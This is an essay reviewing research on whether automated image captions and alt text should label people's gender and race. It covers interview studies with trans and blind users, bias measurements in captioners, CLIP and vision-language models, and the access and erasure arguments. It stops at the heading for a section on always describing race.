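For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by phone about automatic gender recognition. Three worked in technology. All 13 had serious concerns, and one said the software sounded as if it "could be bio-essentialist", meaning it might reduce gender to biology.

Seven interviewees thought a mistake by software would be worse than one by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven were troubled that computers seem objective. One trans man said that a wrong label from software would feel like "a more precise mathematical analysis of me" than a person's uncertain impression. Two others said that they could at least correct a person. One of those who would mind a software mistake less imagined thinking, "Oh, this machine is stupid".

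Two interviewees also expected trans people to absorb the software's standards and judge their own looks by them. Labels would then strengthen beliefs about what men and women are like through the people photographed as well as through readers. This seems less likely with alt text, which the photographed person may never hear.

None of the interviewees could think of a benefit to users, but Hamidi and colleagues had presented scenarios from marketing, security and robotics, and none about describing pictures to blind people. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the interviews recorded what people feared rather than how they reacted to real labels. The fears about objectivity and correction apply fairly well to captions, but the judgment that the technology is useless does not.

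### Is a caption worse than everyday speech?

People often say "that woman over there", and few listeners would accuse them of essentialising. A defender of gender labels can reasonably ask why software should follow a stricter rule.

Scale is part of what separates automated labels from everyday gendered words, but uniformity matters more. Hanley and colleagues report that people uploaded 350 million images to Facebook each day, while the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago had 2,500 pieces in its whole collection. But people also use gendered words an enormous number of times a day, so the number of labels can't be the whole difference. Speakers disagree about who looks like a woman, and their listeners hear the disagreement, whereas a single model applies the same learned cues to everyone. This could make the boundary between women and men seem firmer than it is.

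Other software can also search and copy captions, unlike passing remarks. Katzman and colleagues warn that labels can make people more visible and so expose them to surveillance, violence or job loss. The risk is serious for a searchable tag such as "transgender" but smaller for "woman" in the alt text of a public photograph, since anyone who can see the photograph can already form the same impression.

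Someone described in speech has a chance to reply, but a person described in a photo caption has that chance only if the website lets them change it. Both kinds of description can happen without consent, since nobody asks permission before saying "that woman" either.

These answers support limits on how software uses labels, but they don't show that the word "woman" is essentialising only when software writes it. Hanley and colleagues make a similar point about museums, whose writers can take more care than software but may still describe people in terms those people didn't choose. An objection to classifying people at all also applies to human-written alt text.

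### Measuring harm in captions

Wang and colleagues developed measurements for all five representational harms and applied them to VinVL, one of the best captioners of its time. They compared its captions with human-written ones for 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions. Their main paper gives results for stereotyping and demeaning. They covered the other three harms in a supplement because those techniques were closer to existing ones.

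To look for stereotyping, they first counted captions with a word that the picture didn't support. The word might name something invisible, be too specific or refer to an object that wasn't there. They found at least one such word in 65% of the captions from COCO and 79% of those from Conceptual Captions. These figures are upper limits and include many harmless cases, since the method could count "street" as an error if the human label was "road".

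To find the errors most likely to involve stereotypes, they calculated how strongly each word went with a social group:

P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

The result is zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose women appear in 50% of pictures, "kitchen" applies to 4%, and both apply to 3%. The result is 0.03 − (0.50 × 0.04) = 0.01. This is above the cut-off of 0.005, so a caption that wrongly mentioned a kitchen would go on the list for a person to check.

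They also tested whether the captioner mentioned the same objects equally often for different groups, after allowing for each object's size and position. Of the 500 most common types of object, 23 showed a difference by perceived gender and 20 by skin tone. For example, the captioner was less likely to mention a tie when annotators had labelled the wearer female. But with the 95% confidence intervals they used, 500 tests would produce about 25 differences by chance, so the totals are weak evidence of stereotyping, even if the result for ties is believable.

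The software produced less demeaning language than the people it learned from. The table shows how many COCO captions had each problem.

| Problem | Human captions | Software captions |
|---|---|---|
| A word from a list of demeaning terms | 58 | 0 |
| One of four known insults, such as "boy" for a Black man | 178 | 27 |
| "Female" as a noun for a woman | 33 | 0 |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because each COCO picture has five human captions and only one from the software. At one human caption per picture, the 178 insults would come to about 36. Most of the insults in both columns involved calling women "girls". On Conceptual Captions, the software used demeaning words from the list in 28 captions and people did so in 37. Wang and colleagues think the software did better because its captions were less varied, so a developer who makes captions more varied may bring some of the insults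 back.

The captioner failed to mention darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why reifying is hard to measure

Researchers can search captions for insults, but no word reliably indicates reifying. If software prints "a woman", it may have relied on her hair or copied the word from her profile. The caption would be the same, but only in the first case would the software be treating hair as a sign of gender.

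Katzman and colleagues suggest several indirect tests. Researchers could check whether gender tags vary with hair length, or alter someone's appearance in a picture and see whether the tag changes. They could also look inside the model, since it may have learned to sort people by gender even if it never prints a gender word. These tests can show which cues a system relies on, but not whether readers come to think of those cues as natural.

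Another of their suggested signs is that a system appears to apply gender tags perfectly, which they consider impossible. Accuracy is then no defence, because a system whose tags are often wrong is misclassifying people, and one whose tags are nearly always right is reifying gender. Since every system with gender tags must fail this test, developers can't use it to judge which system is worse, and it adds nothing to the observation that the tags exist.

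Removing a group's tags is the simplest way to avoid reifying it, but Katzman and colleagues warn that this can erase the group. Making the software's tags equally common for Black and white football players could reduce stereotyping, but it could also hide real differences in their experiences. Wang and colleagues add that a list of banned insults can also remove words that some people use for themselves, such as "twink" among gay men.

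## Who gets labelled and who is just "a person"

Suppose a hospital's website shows two doctors, one white and one Black, and software captions their photographs "a doctor" and "a Black doctor". Both captions are accurate and neither is insulting, but someone who reads many such pairs may come to assume that a doctor is white unless the caption mentions another race.

Linguists call this pattern markedness. People name a category only when it departs from an assumed default. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, trace the idea to the study of speech sounds, where one sound in a pair has a feature that the other lacks. Linguists later applied it to words, such as "lion" (unmarked) and "lioness" (marked). Others applied it to social groups, where "gay" is marked and "straight" is usually left unsaid.

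### Labelling everyone, no one or only some people

Suppose a collection contains photographs of 70 white doctors and 30 Black doctors. The table compares three policies for captioning them.

| Policy | Captions that read "a doctor" | White doctors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Label everyone's race | 0 | None |
| Label no one's race | 100 | 70% |
| Label 20 of the Black doctors | 80 | 87.5% |

Under the last policy, a missing label is evidence that a doctor is white. An accuracy test would show no errors, because all 20 labels are correct.

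Selective labelling can give readers a more accurate idea of the photographs than labelling no one, though. A reader who pictures every unlabelled doctor as white would be wrong about 30 doctors if the captioner labelled no one, but about only 10 if it labelled 20 of the Black doctors. But the selective labels also confirm the reader's assumption that unlabelled doctors are white. Labelling everyone would avoid this conflict, although it would put a race label on 100 people instead of 20.

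Selective labelling also distributes mistakes unevenly, since someone who never gets a label can't get a wrong one.

### How people captioned the training pictures

Captioning systems could have learned this pattern from the people who wrote their training captions. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined 697 pictures whose captions contained the word "baby". Each picture had five captions by different people. The table shows how many pictures had at least one caption that mentioned race or skin colour.

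| Babies who looked | Pictures | Pictures with a label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

With only 12 labelled pictures, the exact rates are uncertain. But the captions of those pictures also differed in how often they mentioned race or skin colour. For white babies, 5 of the 25 captions did so (one per baby), compared with 9 of 15 for Asian babies and 8 of 20 for Black babies.

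When caption writers did use labels, they were often guessing. Van Miltenburg found that they called many dark-skinned people "African-American" wherever the picture was taken, and called people who looked Asian "Chinese" or "Japanese".

Caption writers for the larger COCO collection rarely mentioned race, but they did so far more often for people who appeared Black than for people who appeared white. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, estimate the rates at 0.54% and 0.03%, an 18-fold difference. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

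Still, the writers left out race for more than 99% of people in both groups. A reader of COCO captions could therefore infer almost nothing about race from a missing label, unlike a reader of the captions for the 100 doctors. The imbalance appears only in the few captions that mention race.

Zhao and colleagues also trained six captioners on COCO, five of which never used a race word. The rarity of such words in the training captions doesn't fully explain this. One captioner never used "Japanese", which appeared there 69 times, but did use "soaked", which appeared 61 times. The sixth captioner used racial or cultural words in 14 captions. For 10 of those pictures, no human had used such a word, and in at least two cases the captioner's word ("Indian" and "Mexican") was wrong.

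### Identical portraits, different tags

People in everyday photographs differ in their clothes and surroundings, which might affect whether a writer mentions race. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by using 597 portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt against a white background. They asked crowd workers in the United States and India for ten tags per portrait. The table shows how often workers included at least one tag about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

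| Portraits of | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62% | 62% |
| Asian men | 58% | 51% |
| Black men | 42% | 44% |
| Black women | 40% | 35% |
| White men | 39% | 29% |
| White women | 28% | 30% |
| Latina women | 39% | 29% |
| Latino men | 31% | 31% |

The workers clearly marked Asian people. The evidence is weaker for Black people, since the gap with white people was statistically significant for Black men but not for Black women. Workers also mentioned race for white people far more often than COCO's caption writers did, probably because they had to find ten things to write about a plain portrait. Instructions can therefore change how strongly people mark a group.

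These workers showed little sign of treating men as the default. In the United States, they mentioned gender in 75% of their descriptions of white men and 75% of those of white women.

People may label a group simply because they see it less often. Burns and colleagues note that people tend to over-report unusual combinations, such as a "male nurse" or a "green banana". That could explain part of the pattern in COCO, where lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by about 7.5 to 1. This explanation fits the portraits less well, because the set contained almost equal numbers of Asian and Latino people, but workers mentioned race much more often for the Asian people. Workers in India also mentioned race less often for white people than for Asian people, although white people are uncommon in India.

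A reader can't tell why a caption labels someone's gender or race. Someone who writes "a male nurse" may think men shouldn't be nurses or may only be trying to be informative.

### Which faces CLIP matched to "person"

Wolfe and Caliskan looked for the same pattern in CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists.

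The test used face photographs from FairFace, a collection in which crowd workers had labelled each person's apparent race, gender and age. For each photograph, Wolfe and Caliskan compared the score for "a photo of a person" with the scores for seven alternatives, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted the face as unmarked if the neutral text scored highest.

CLIP gave no race label to 47.9% of white faces. The figure was under 17% for Middle Eastern faces and 5.0% or less for Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. In a separate comparison between "person" and gender labels, CLIP matched 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women to "person".

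CLIP's labelling also varied with age. "Person" was a closer match than any age label for 57.9% of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and under 1% of children under ten. Among people in their fifties, this was true of 47.4% of men and only 25.3% of women. The model's closest match for "person" was therefore roughly a white man between 20 and 60.

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar CLIP's lists of numbers for pictures were within each group, on a scale where 1 means they all point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indian people. They interpret the higher figure as a sign that CLIP gives more weight to race in pictures of Indian people. But among age groups, children under three had the highest figure, and they may look more alike. Similarity among the photographs could therefore explain some of the difference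 between the racial groups.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" for white faces in three collections. CLIP ranked the neutral text higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of these faces, so in the third collection it ranked "white person" higher for most of them. For Black and Asian faces, it generally ranked the text that named their race higher, so the contrast between groups remained. These results cover one model and one form of wording, and CLIP only ranks texts that someone supplies, so they don't show what a captioner would write.

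A default of this kind can affect other software built on the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and Caliskan with a question-answering system that used CLIP. They tested the system on portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which were taken in the United States. It identified 97% of the white people as "American", but only 3% of the Asian people.

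Some taggers applied the word "person" unevenly. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues ran six commercial taggers on 597 portraits of people in grey T-shirts. Google's tagger gave no tag such as "person" or "human" to 289 of the 307 women (94%) and 203 of the 290 men (70%), although it tagged nearly all of them "face". The clear gap in its results was between women and men. It omitted these tags for 88% of Black women and 96% of white women, although Barlas and colleagues emphasise errors about Black women.

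### What newer models write

The models behind later description apps write whole paragraphs, so researchers can count how often each word appears. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, with equal numbers for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They asked several models to describe each photograph 16 times, then looked for words that were unusually common in descriptions of one group.

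They report that "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of those groups, while "white" was much rarer in descriptions of white people. The ten most distinctive words in GPT-4V's descriptions of Asian people included "asian", but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had no race word in its top ten for either Asian or Black people. Its lists were mostly words for objects, such as "laptop" and "truck", along with "braids" for Black people.

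Both of those models used gender words for women and men, so they didn't reserve "person" for men. The results show that racial marking continued after CLIP but isn't inevitable. Most of the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the results can't establish what the models of late 2026 do.

### Guesses about people whose gender is not visible

A model that avoids labelling anyone may still have a default. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested this on Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5, four small models that anyone can download. They used over 800 synthetic pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces missing or hidden. An annotator discarded any pictures with visible signs of gender.

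The researchers first gave each model the prompt "Describe what this person is doing." Three models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and it usually labelled people as male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men, but it described more of the hairdressers as women (27%) than as men (8%). The prompt may have encouraged neutral answers because it already contained the word "person".

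They then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table shows how often each model guessed "male" for ten of the occupations, next to the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
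| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

No single picture has a right answer, but the models clearly tended to guess "male". They did so for most hairdressers and babysitters, although nearly all American workers in those jobs are women. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to explain a guess about a florist, it wrote that people typically associate flower shops with women, added that the job isn't gender-specific, and guessed "male".

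This differs from the captioner that wrote "man" on the basis of a motorcycle in the image. If the models had relied on occupational stereotypes, they would have predicted "female" for hairdressers.

Qwen2-VL, however, guessed "male" less often for pilots than for hairdressers, which fits neither a stereotype nor the workforce figures. Perhaps the pictures contained hints, such as build or posture, that the annotator missed. Asking a panel of people to guess from the same pictures would help to settle this.

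### Measuring associations inside the models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models associated these pictures with men before producing an answer. The lists of numbers inside such a model each represent one patch of the picture, and they change from layer to layer. The researchers converted each patch's numbers into a form they could compare with the numbers for words. They then found the 20 closest words in two equal lists, one of male words such as "father" and one of female words such as "mother". The patch's score is

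(female words − male words) / 20

If 13 of the 20 words are female and 7 are male, the score is 0.3. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Scores leaned male in every layer for pictures of firefighters, and female in every layer for pictures of nurses and makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the final layers, and the models' combined guesses were mostly "male". The researchers found no occupation with the opposite pattern, a male-leaning score and mostly "female" guesses.

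A version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to give polite, neutral answers showed the same pattern in a milder form, so this training seems to have strengthened the pattern rather than created it.

The score seems to measure something that affects the answers. When the researchers removed a gender direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, much as BioPro does, the model's "female" guesses for nurses fell from 65% to 30%, though the test used only 20 pictures per occupation.

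It is less clear that a female-leaning score means the model represents the person as a woman. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the score. A florist's picture might lean female because of the flowers. If so, a later "male" guess would not suppress any judgement about the florist. The measure has no category for non-binary people. It also depends on how image patches are converted for comparison with words, and the researchers have not tested how much a different conversion would change the results.

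A check of the scores against real photographs used only ten pictures per condition. For construction workers, the scores for real and synthetic images changed in very similar ways across the layers. The match for nurses was weaker and not statistically significant, and some of the photographs used for nurses showed doctors.

### What readers picture when they hear "person"

Readers may themselves assume that a generic person is male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this assumption as one of the most robust findings in social psychology, citing research on generic "he" among other work. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites experiments in which listeners tended to think of men when they heard masculine words used generically, even after being explicitly told to include everyone.

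Those experiments suggest that listeners don't treat generic masculine words as neutral. But "person" isn't a masculine word, and many writers use it to avoid this effect. The experiments don't show whether someone who hears "a person at a bus stop" pictures a man, or pictures someone white. They also didn't test blind people listening to image descriptions.

Researchers could test this by reading neutral captions to blind and sighted people and later asking what they had imagined. Participants should be able to answer that they didn't imagine a gender. The captions should also vary the activity, because a listener may picture a man with a skateboard and a woman with a bunch of flowers even if "person" alone suggests neither.

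Image generators offer a rough comparison, since they have to depict "a person" as someone specific. Balestri made 3,200 images with two commercial generators, using "a person" and three similar prompts. More than 96% of the people in each generator's output looked white. Google's generator produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men. The results show that software can have a strong white default without a male one, though they can't show what readers imagine when they read "a person".

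### Does neutral wording remove the default?

If a captioner uses "a person" for everyone, readers cannot infer anything from a missing label. Both doctors on the hospital's website become "a doctor". Neutral wording removes the default from the captions, which is an advantage over selective labelling.

Neutral captions can hide a model's default without removing it. A blind user who hears "a person is cutting someone's hair" might ask whether the hairdresser is a man or a woman, and a model like those in the 2026 study would probably answer "male". The user might reasonably assume that something in the image supported that answer. A model that could answer "I can't tell" might avoid this problem, but the researchers' question did not offer that option. Neutral captions also have no effect on an image search that uses the model's internal numbers directly.

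Neutral wording also doesn't correct a reader's assumptions. A sighted reader who expects a white doctor can see from the photograph that the doctor is Black, but a blind reader with the same expectation hears only "a doctor". How often this happens depends on how many readers have such expectations, which the experiments on masculine words can't establish.

Partly neutral policies can also bring selective labelling back. Suppose a company allows race words only when the captioner's confidence is very high, as a Facebook representative once suggested. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed more often about who was Black than about who was white. If a captioner's confidence followed the same pattern, it would label a larger share of Black people by race and describe a larger share of white people as just "a person", even with the same threshold for everyone. The company could detect this by comparing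 how often each group is labelled, even if every label is correct.

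## Whether leaving labels out causes harm

Captioning both people on the hospital's website as "a doctor" treats them alike, but a blind visitor then learns less about them than a sighted one does. Critics of omission say this wrongs the visitor. Some add that it harms the group whose label is missing, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

### The access argument

The argument that omission wrongs blind readers has four steps:

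1. Blind readers should be able to learn from a picture what sighted viewers learn from it.
2. Sighted viewers usually learn a person's apparent gender and race.
3. A caption with only the word "person" withholds this information.
4. Withholding it wrongs blind readers.

Hanley and colleagues quote the Cooper Hewitt museum's guidelines, whose general rule is that writers should tell blind readers about anything visible in the picture. The guidelines warn that writers who try to be politically correct tend to remove information. Bahram, who advised the museum, thinks avoiding a subject such as disability because it is difficult leads to "implicit censorship".

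Taken literally, the museum's rule would require too much. A photograph of a street contains thousands of visible details, and nobody would listen to a description of them all. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) proposes a more workable standard, "equivalent access to meaning", under which writers must decide what to leave out. By this standard, a caption for a suffrage march should mention women, but a caption for a raincoat advertisement may not need to.

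In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users about how to describe people, and one of them, Tracey, suggested a standard between these two. Tracey argued that if a sighted person gets clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information". This standard avoids endless descriptions because it covers only the details that sighted people pick up. Those details include more than the picture's main point, since people notice a stranger's apparent gender even in an advertisement.

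### Appearance, identity and what viewers learn

The second step concerns apparent gender and race, and most sighted viewers form an impression of both without trying. The objection that viewers see hair, clothes and skin, none of which is an identity, is true but doesn't affect this step. Viewers usually agree about who looks like a woman, but they agree much less about the race of people with mixed ancestry or from smaller groups, so the access argument is weaker for race labels in those cases.

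The argument also implies that captions should convey the impression sighted viewers form, even when it is false. Most passers-by take the man at the bus stop for a woman, so the argument supports the caption "a woman", which conflicts with his interest in not being mislabelled. A caption could avoid the conflict by making clear that it reports an impression, or by describing his appearance. Nearly all of Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred descriptions of appearance when the describer didn't know the person.

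Bennett and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaving race out of captions would help blind readers to ignore it. Blind people also judge race from voices and behaviour, and from visual cues that other people pass on. At the 2020 convention of the National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation, Black blind activists described many racist encounters with other blind people.

### Does writing a feature down exaggerate it?

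A sighted viewer sees someone's expression, clothes and surroundings along with their race, and may give their race little thought. A caption can mention only a few of these details. In "a Black woman reading", two of the four words concern race and gender. Sophie, another of Bennett and colleagues' participants, worried that a writer's choice of emphasis could bias readers, so that "you're not getting the same information as if you were just looking". Katzman and colleagues similarly argue that tags affect what people consider important in a picture.

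This objection rests on the same standard as the access argument, that blind readers should get what sighted viewers get. A label in every caption may overemphasise gender or race, but omitting it gives blind readers less than sighted viewers get, so the objection doesn't support a blocklist. A longer description would reduce the problem, because a label stands out less among forty words than among four.

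Nobody knows how large an effect leaving out labels has. Hanley and colleagues note that researchers still need to study what blind readers infer from the details in a description.

### Is withholding a label a wrong?

The third step doesn't hold for every picture. An article may give the person's name and pronouns, and a friend of the person already knows them. Some software also mentions gender and race unprompted. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a description by Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, that begins with "a confident young Black woman".

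One complaint about withholding this information from captions is that it is paternalistic, meaning the company restricts readers for their own good. Hanley and colleagues suggest that it might be paternalistic to remove every visual detail that hints at gender, because the company would be deciding whether blind readers may draw conclusions from appearance. The complaint is weaker if the company describes hair and clothes and leaves out only "woman". It also depends on the company's motive. Facebook wanted to save blind users from making embarrassing comments, which is a paternalistic reason, but it also wanted to protect the people in the photographs, which is not.

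Tracey also complained that leaving out what sighted people can see may suggest that blind people don't need that information or don't make judgements based on it. This could insult even a reader who has no use for the label.

However, a wrong label doesn't give the reader much access. The foundation's post calls unreliable captions "the illusion of access". Access is still a reason for companies to include labels, but its strength depends partly on what readers would do with them.

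### When blind readers want to know

Bennett and colleagues chose participants who might both rely on image descriptions and be harmed by bad ones. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Eleven were non-binary, transgender or otherwise not cisgender. Three belonged to both groups.

Eleven of the 25 participants often wondered what people looked like and thought this information should be available on request, although all but one of them were generally embarrassed to ask. Participants also described four situations where this information was particularly important. The paper's list gives 13 participants for the second situation below and 12 for the third, but its running text reverses these numbers.

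| Situation | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is the topic of conversation | 19 | Blue disagreed online with a Black activist, who said he was talking to a woman as a typical man would. He hadn't known she was a woman. |
| Learning who appears in the media | 12 or 13 | Sasqya has wavy, frizzy hair and distrusts hair products aimed at people who don't look like her. |
| "Reading a room", to find similar people or decide how openly to speak | 12 or 13 | Sophie, who is Indian, learned late that a colleague was Black. She might have talked to her earlier about race and pay. |
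| Looking for a particular perspective | 10 | Kai searched several websites to find out whether a business owner was a Black woman. |

A label based on a photograph would help in only some of these cases. Kai wanted to know whether the owner was a Black woman, and a captioner could report only that she looked like one. Sasqya would learn more from a description of the model's hair than from a racial label. But a label might have been enough for another participant, Jay. Someone had posted a word that is acceptable only when members of a certain group use it. A sighted friend knew that the poster was a person of colour, but Jay did not and would probably have challenged the poster.

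Participants wanted to hear more about other people's appearance than they wrote about their own. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, 21 added descriptions, but only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, and not in every picture. Most assumed that their readers already knew them. Of the other 19, 11 thought they would describe their appearance in a public post, and 16 would if they were discussing their race, gender or disabilities. These responses suggest that a stranger's photograph needs more description than a friend's.

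These counts don't show how common such views are among blind people. Bennett recruited participants through her own contacts, particularly leaders of activist groups. The researchers warn that these participants may have been unusually willing to discuss identity and unusually aware of AI bias.

### Evidence from other blind users

In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) asked 28 blind and low-vision people what image descriptions should contain in seven kinds of source, including news, shopping, job and dating websites. For five of the seven, at least one participant wanted to know people's gender, and the same was true of race or diversity. One thought mentioning race in news pictures would help hold the press accountable for racial profiling. Another wanted to know whether a company's board members were "a bunch of white guys".

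Participants disagreed about when to mention race. Some thought it necessary when a picture accompanied a story about social justice or culture. Others wanted the same information as sighted people, which would mean mentioning race whenever it was apparent. Still others doubted that a viewer could tell a person's race from a picture and thought that perhaps only the person shown could say.

Stangl and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, because they wanted to find the range of opinions. They collected ratings but set them aside. A score of 3 ("undecided") could come from someone who didn't care or someone who found the question ethically complicated. Some answers were also hypothetical, since none of the participants had visited a dating website.

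Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, spoke to 14 users of Be My AI, the app feature for which OpenAI planned an exception to its refusals. All 14 had used demographic descriptions in practice. One enjoyed hearing that a friend was East Asian, because blind people don't always know such things, and said "I'd like access to it".

Eight of the 14 users had found the app's descriptions of people inaccurate or insensitive, mostly about gender and age. In one case the app got someone's gender wrong after mistaking a hidden ponytail for short hair. In another it called a woman with short hair "a person". Xie and colleagues discuss this second case as inaccurate gender identification, although the description was true and a developer might consider it suitably cautious. A third user disliked hearing "an old woman" when the only evidence was grey hair, and would have preferred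 "a woman with grey hair".

Blind users can most easily catch a wrong label when they know the person, as one mother did when the app overestimated her daughter's age by a year. They would rarely notice a wrong label on a stranger, so interviews probably miss many errors.

All three studies recorded what people wanted and what they remembered. None compared readers who heard demographic labels with readers who didn't, so the studies can't show how often leaving labels out leads to a misunderstanding or a missed friendship. Cases like Blue's and Sophie's show that missing information can matter, but neither was reading a caption that a company had made neutral.

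### Readers who have been misdescribed

Nineteen of Bennett and colleagues' participants knew that others had misjudged their identity, usually their race or gender. Thirteen said this had affected them significantly or still did. These 13 included nine of the 11 participants who were not cisgender, but only four of the 17 people of colour. In this small group, being misgendered seems to have done more harm than having one's race guessed wrongly.

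People, rather than software, made most of the mistakes. Aqua, who had worked hard to teach others to write image descriptions, found it "pretty painful" when people misgendered them in those descriptions. But some participants had also tried Microsoft's Seeing AI, which guessed age and gender. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, photographed themself out of curiosity. The app described them sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man, which Creo found entertaining and frustrating.

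Most participants were at first excited by the idea of AI that could describe race, gender and disability. After the interviewers asked them to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation, they divided:

- Six still wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them later.
- Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the participants' concerns.
- Ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate, given existing discrimination.

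Parker supported release even if the software got some people's identities wrong, saying "I favor something rather than nothing". Tracey had argued for comparable information but dreaded having to correct the software's guess about gender after every upload. Others who wanted to wait feared that biased descriptions would spread prejudice among blind people, who might have no other source to check. Some thought releasing a feature known to cause harm would imply lower ethical standards for technology that serves disabled people.

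The ten sceptics also distrusted companies that had exploited personal data, and they doubted that fixed categories could capture identity. Taylor pointed out that two people who look the same may differ in gender and race.

People make the access argument on behalf of readers like these, yet 19 of the 25 opposed releasing such descriptions at the time or doubted that companies should offer them at all. The interviews may have influenced this result, because although 15 participants mentioned bias in AI first, the interviewers raised it with the others. The software has also improved since 2021, which might change the minds of people who worried about mistakes but wouldn't answer Taylor's objection.

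### Withheld information, erasure and assumed whiteness

Suppose the Black doctor's portrait has the caption "a doctor". A blind reader who forms no idea of the doctor's race lacks a piece of information, while one who pictures a white doctor has a false belief. If the portrait illustrates an article about the hospital's first Black surgeon, the caption leaves out the reason for the picture and may add to a history of overlooking Black doctors. Critics may call all three cases "erasure", but the word fits the last one best.

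*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-processing software, lists six things researchers should specify before they can establish erasure. The table applies them to an example from Katzman and colleagues, in which a system tags a picture of marching suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street".

| Component | Meaning | The suffragists |
|---|---|---|
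| Target | Who or what the output may erase | The marchers' gender and its importance to the protest |
| Object of analysis | The output to examine | The three tags |
| Background conditions | Harmful patterns that the output should not repeat | A history of playing down injustice against women |
| Base knowledge | Information that the output should reflect | What the photograph shows |
| Alternative | An output that repeats the pattern less | Tags that include "women" and "suffragists" |
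| De-emphasis | How the output makes the target less prominent | It uses generic words in place of specific ones |

By this definition, omission alone is not erasure. Captioning an image of a man as "a person in a yellow raincoat" gives no prominence to gender, but it is hard to name a harmful pattern that the caption repeats. A critic could point to the habit of treating men as the default, but would then need to suggest a better caption, and "a woman in a yellow raincoat" would be inaccurate.

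Disagreements about erasure may also stem from different views of the base knowledge, meaning the information a caption should reflect. Liu and colleagues wouldn't blame a translation for leaving out something that wasn't in the original text. Likewise, a caption that leaves out someone's gender identity doesn't erase it if captions should reflect only what a photograph can establish. But leaving out apparent gender could be erasure if captions should reflect what sighted viewers perceive and the other conditions hold.

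Adding a label can also erase someone. Liu and colleagues argue that misgendering can erase an individual's gender and, more broadly, treat trans and non-binary identities as illegitimate. A captioner that calls every non-binary person "a man" or "a woman" does this even if it has no other words available, because a caption can be worse than an alternative the system is unable to produce. Calling a non-binary person "a person" may erase less.

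Researchers have measured some kinds of erasure, but not the omission of race labels where race is relevant. Wang and colleagues tested whether a captioner left out darker-skinned people more often, but they checked only whether it mentioned the people at all. The caption "a doctor" would pass that test even in an article about the first Black surgeon. Someone would have to judge whether race mattered in that article before counting the caption as a failure.

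Whether someone is assumed to be white depends on the reader as well as the caption. Adegbite (2022), in *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes*, quotes a tweet by Haben Girma, a deafblind human rights lawyer: "I'm so used to blind people saying they thought I was white". Girma asked people who write image descriptions not to leave out race. Bennett and colleagues heard similar accounts from their participants. Blind people regularly assumed that one participant, Sophie, was white, and another had changed their name to one from their own culture, hoping to prevent the assumption.

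These accounts are good evidence that some blind people assume others are white, but weaker evidence that missing labels are the cause. Sophie said that people judged her by the way she talked, and Girma didn't say in the tweet why people made the assumption. Researchers have not yet measured how often readers of neutral captions picture someone white.

### The case for always describing race

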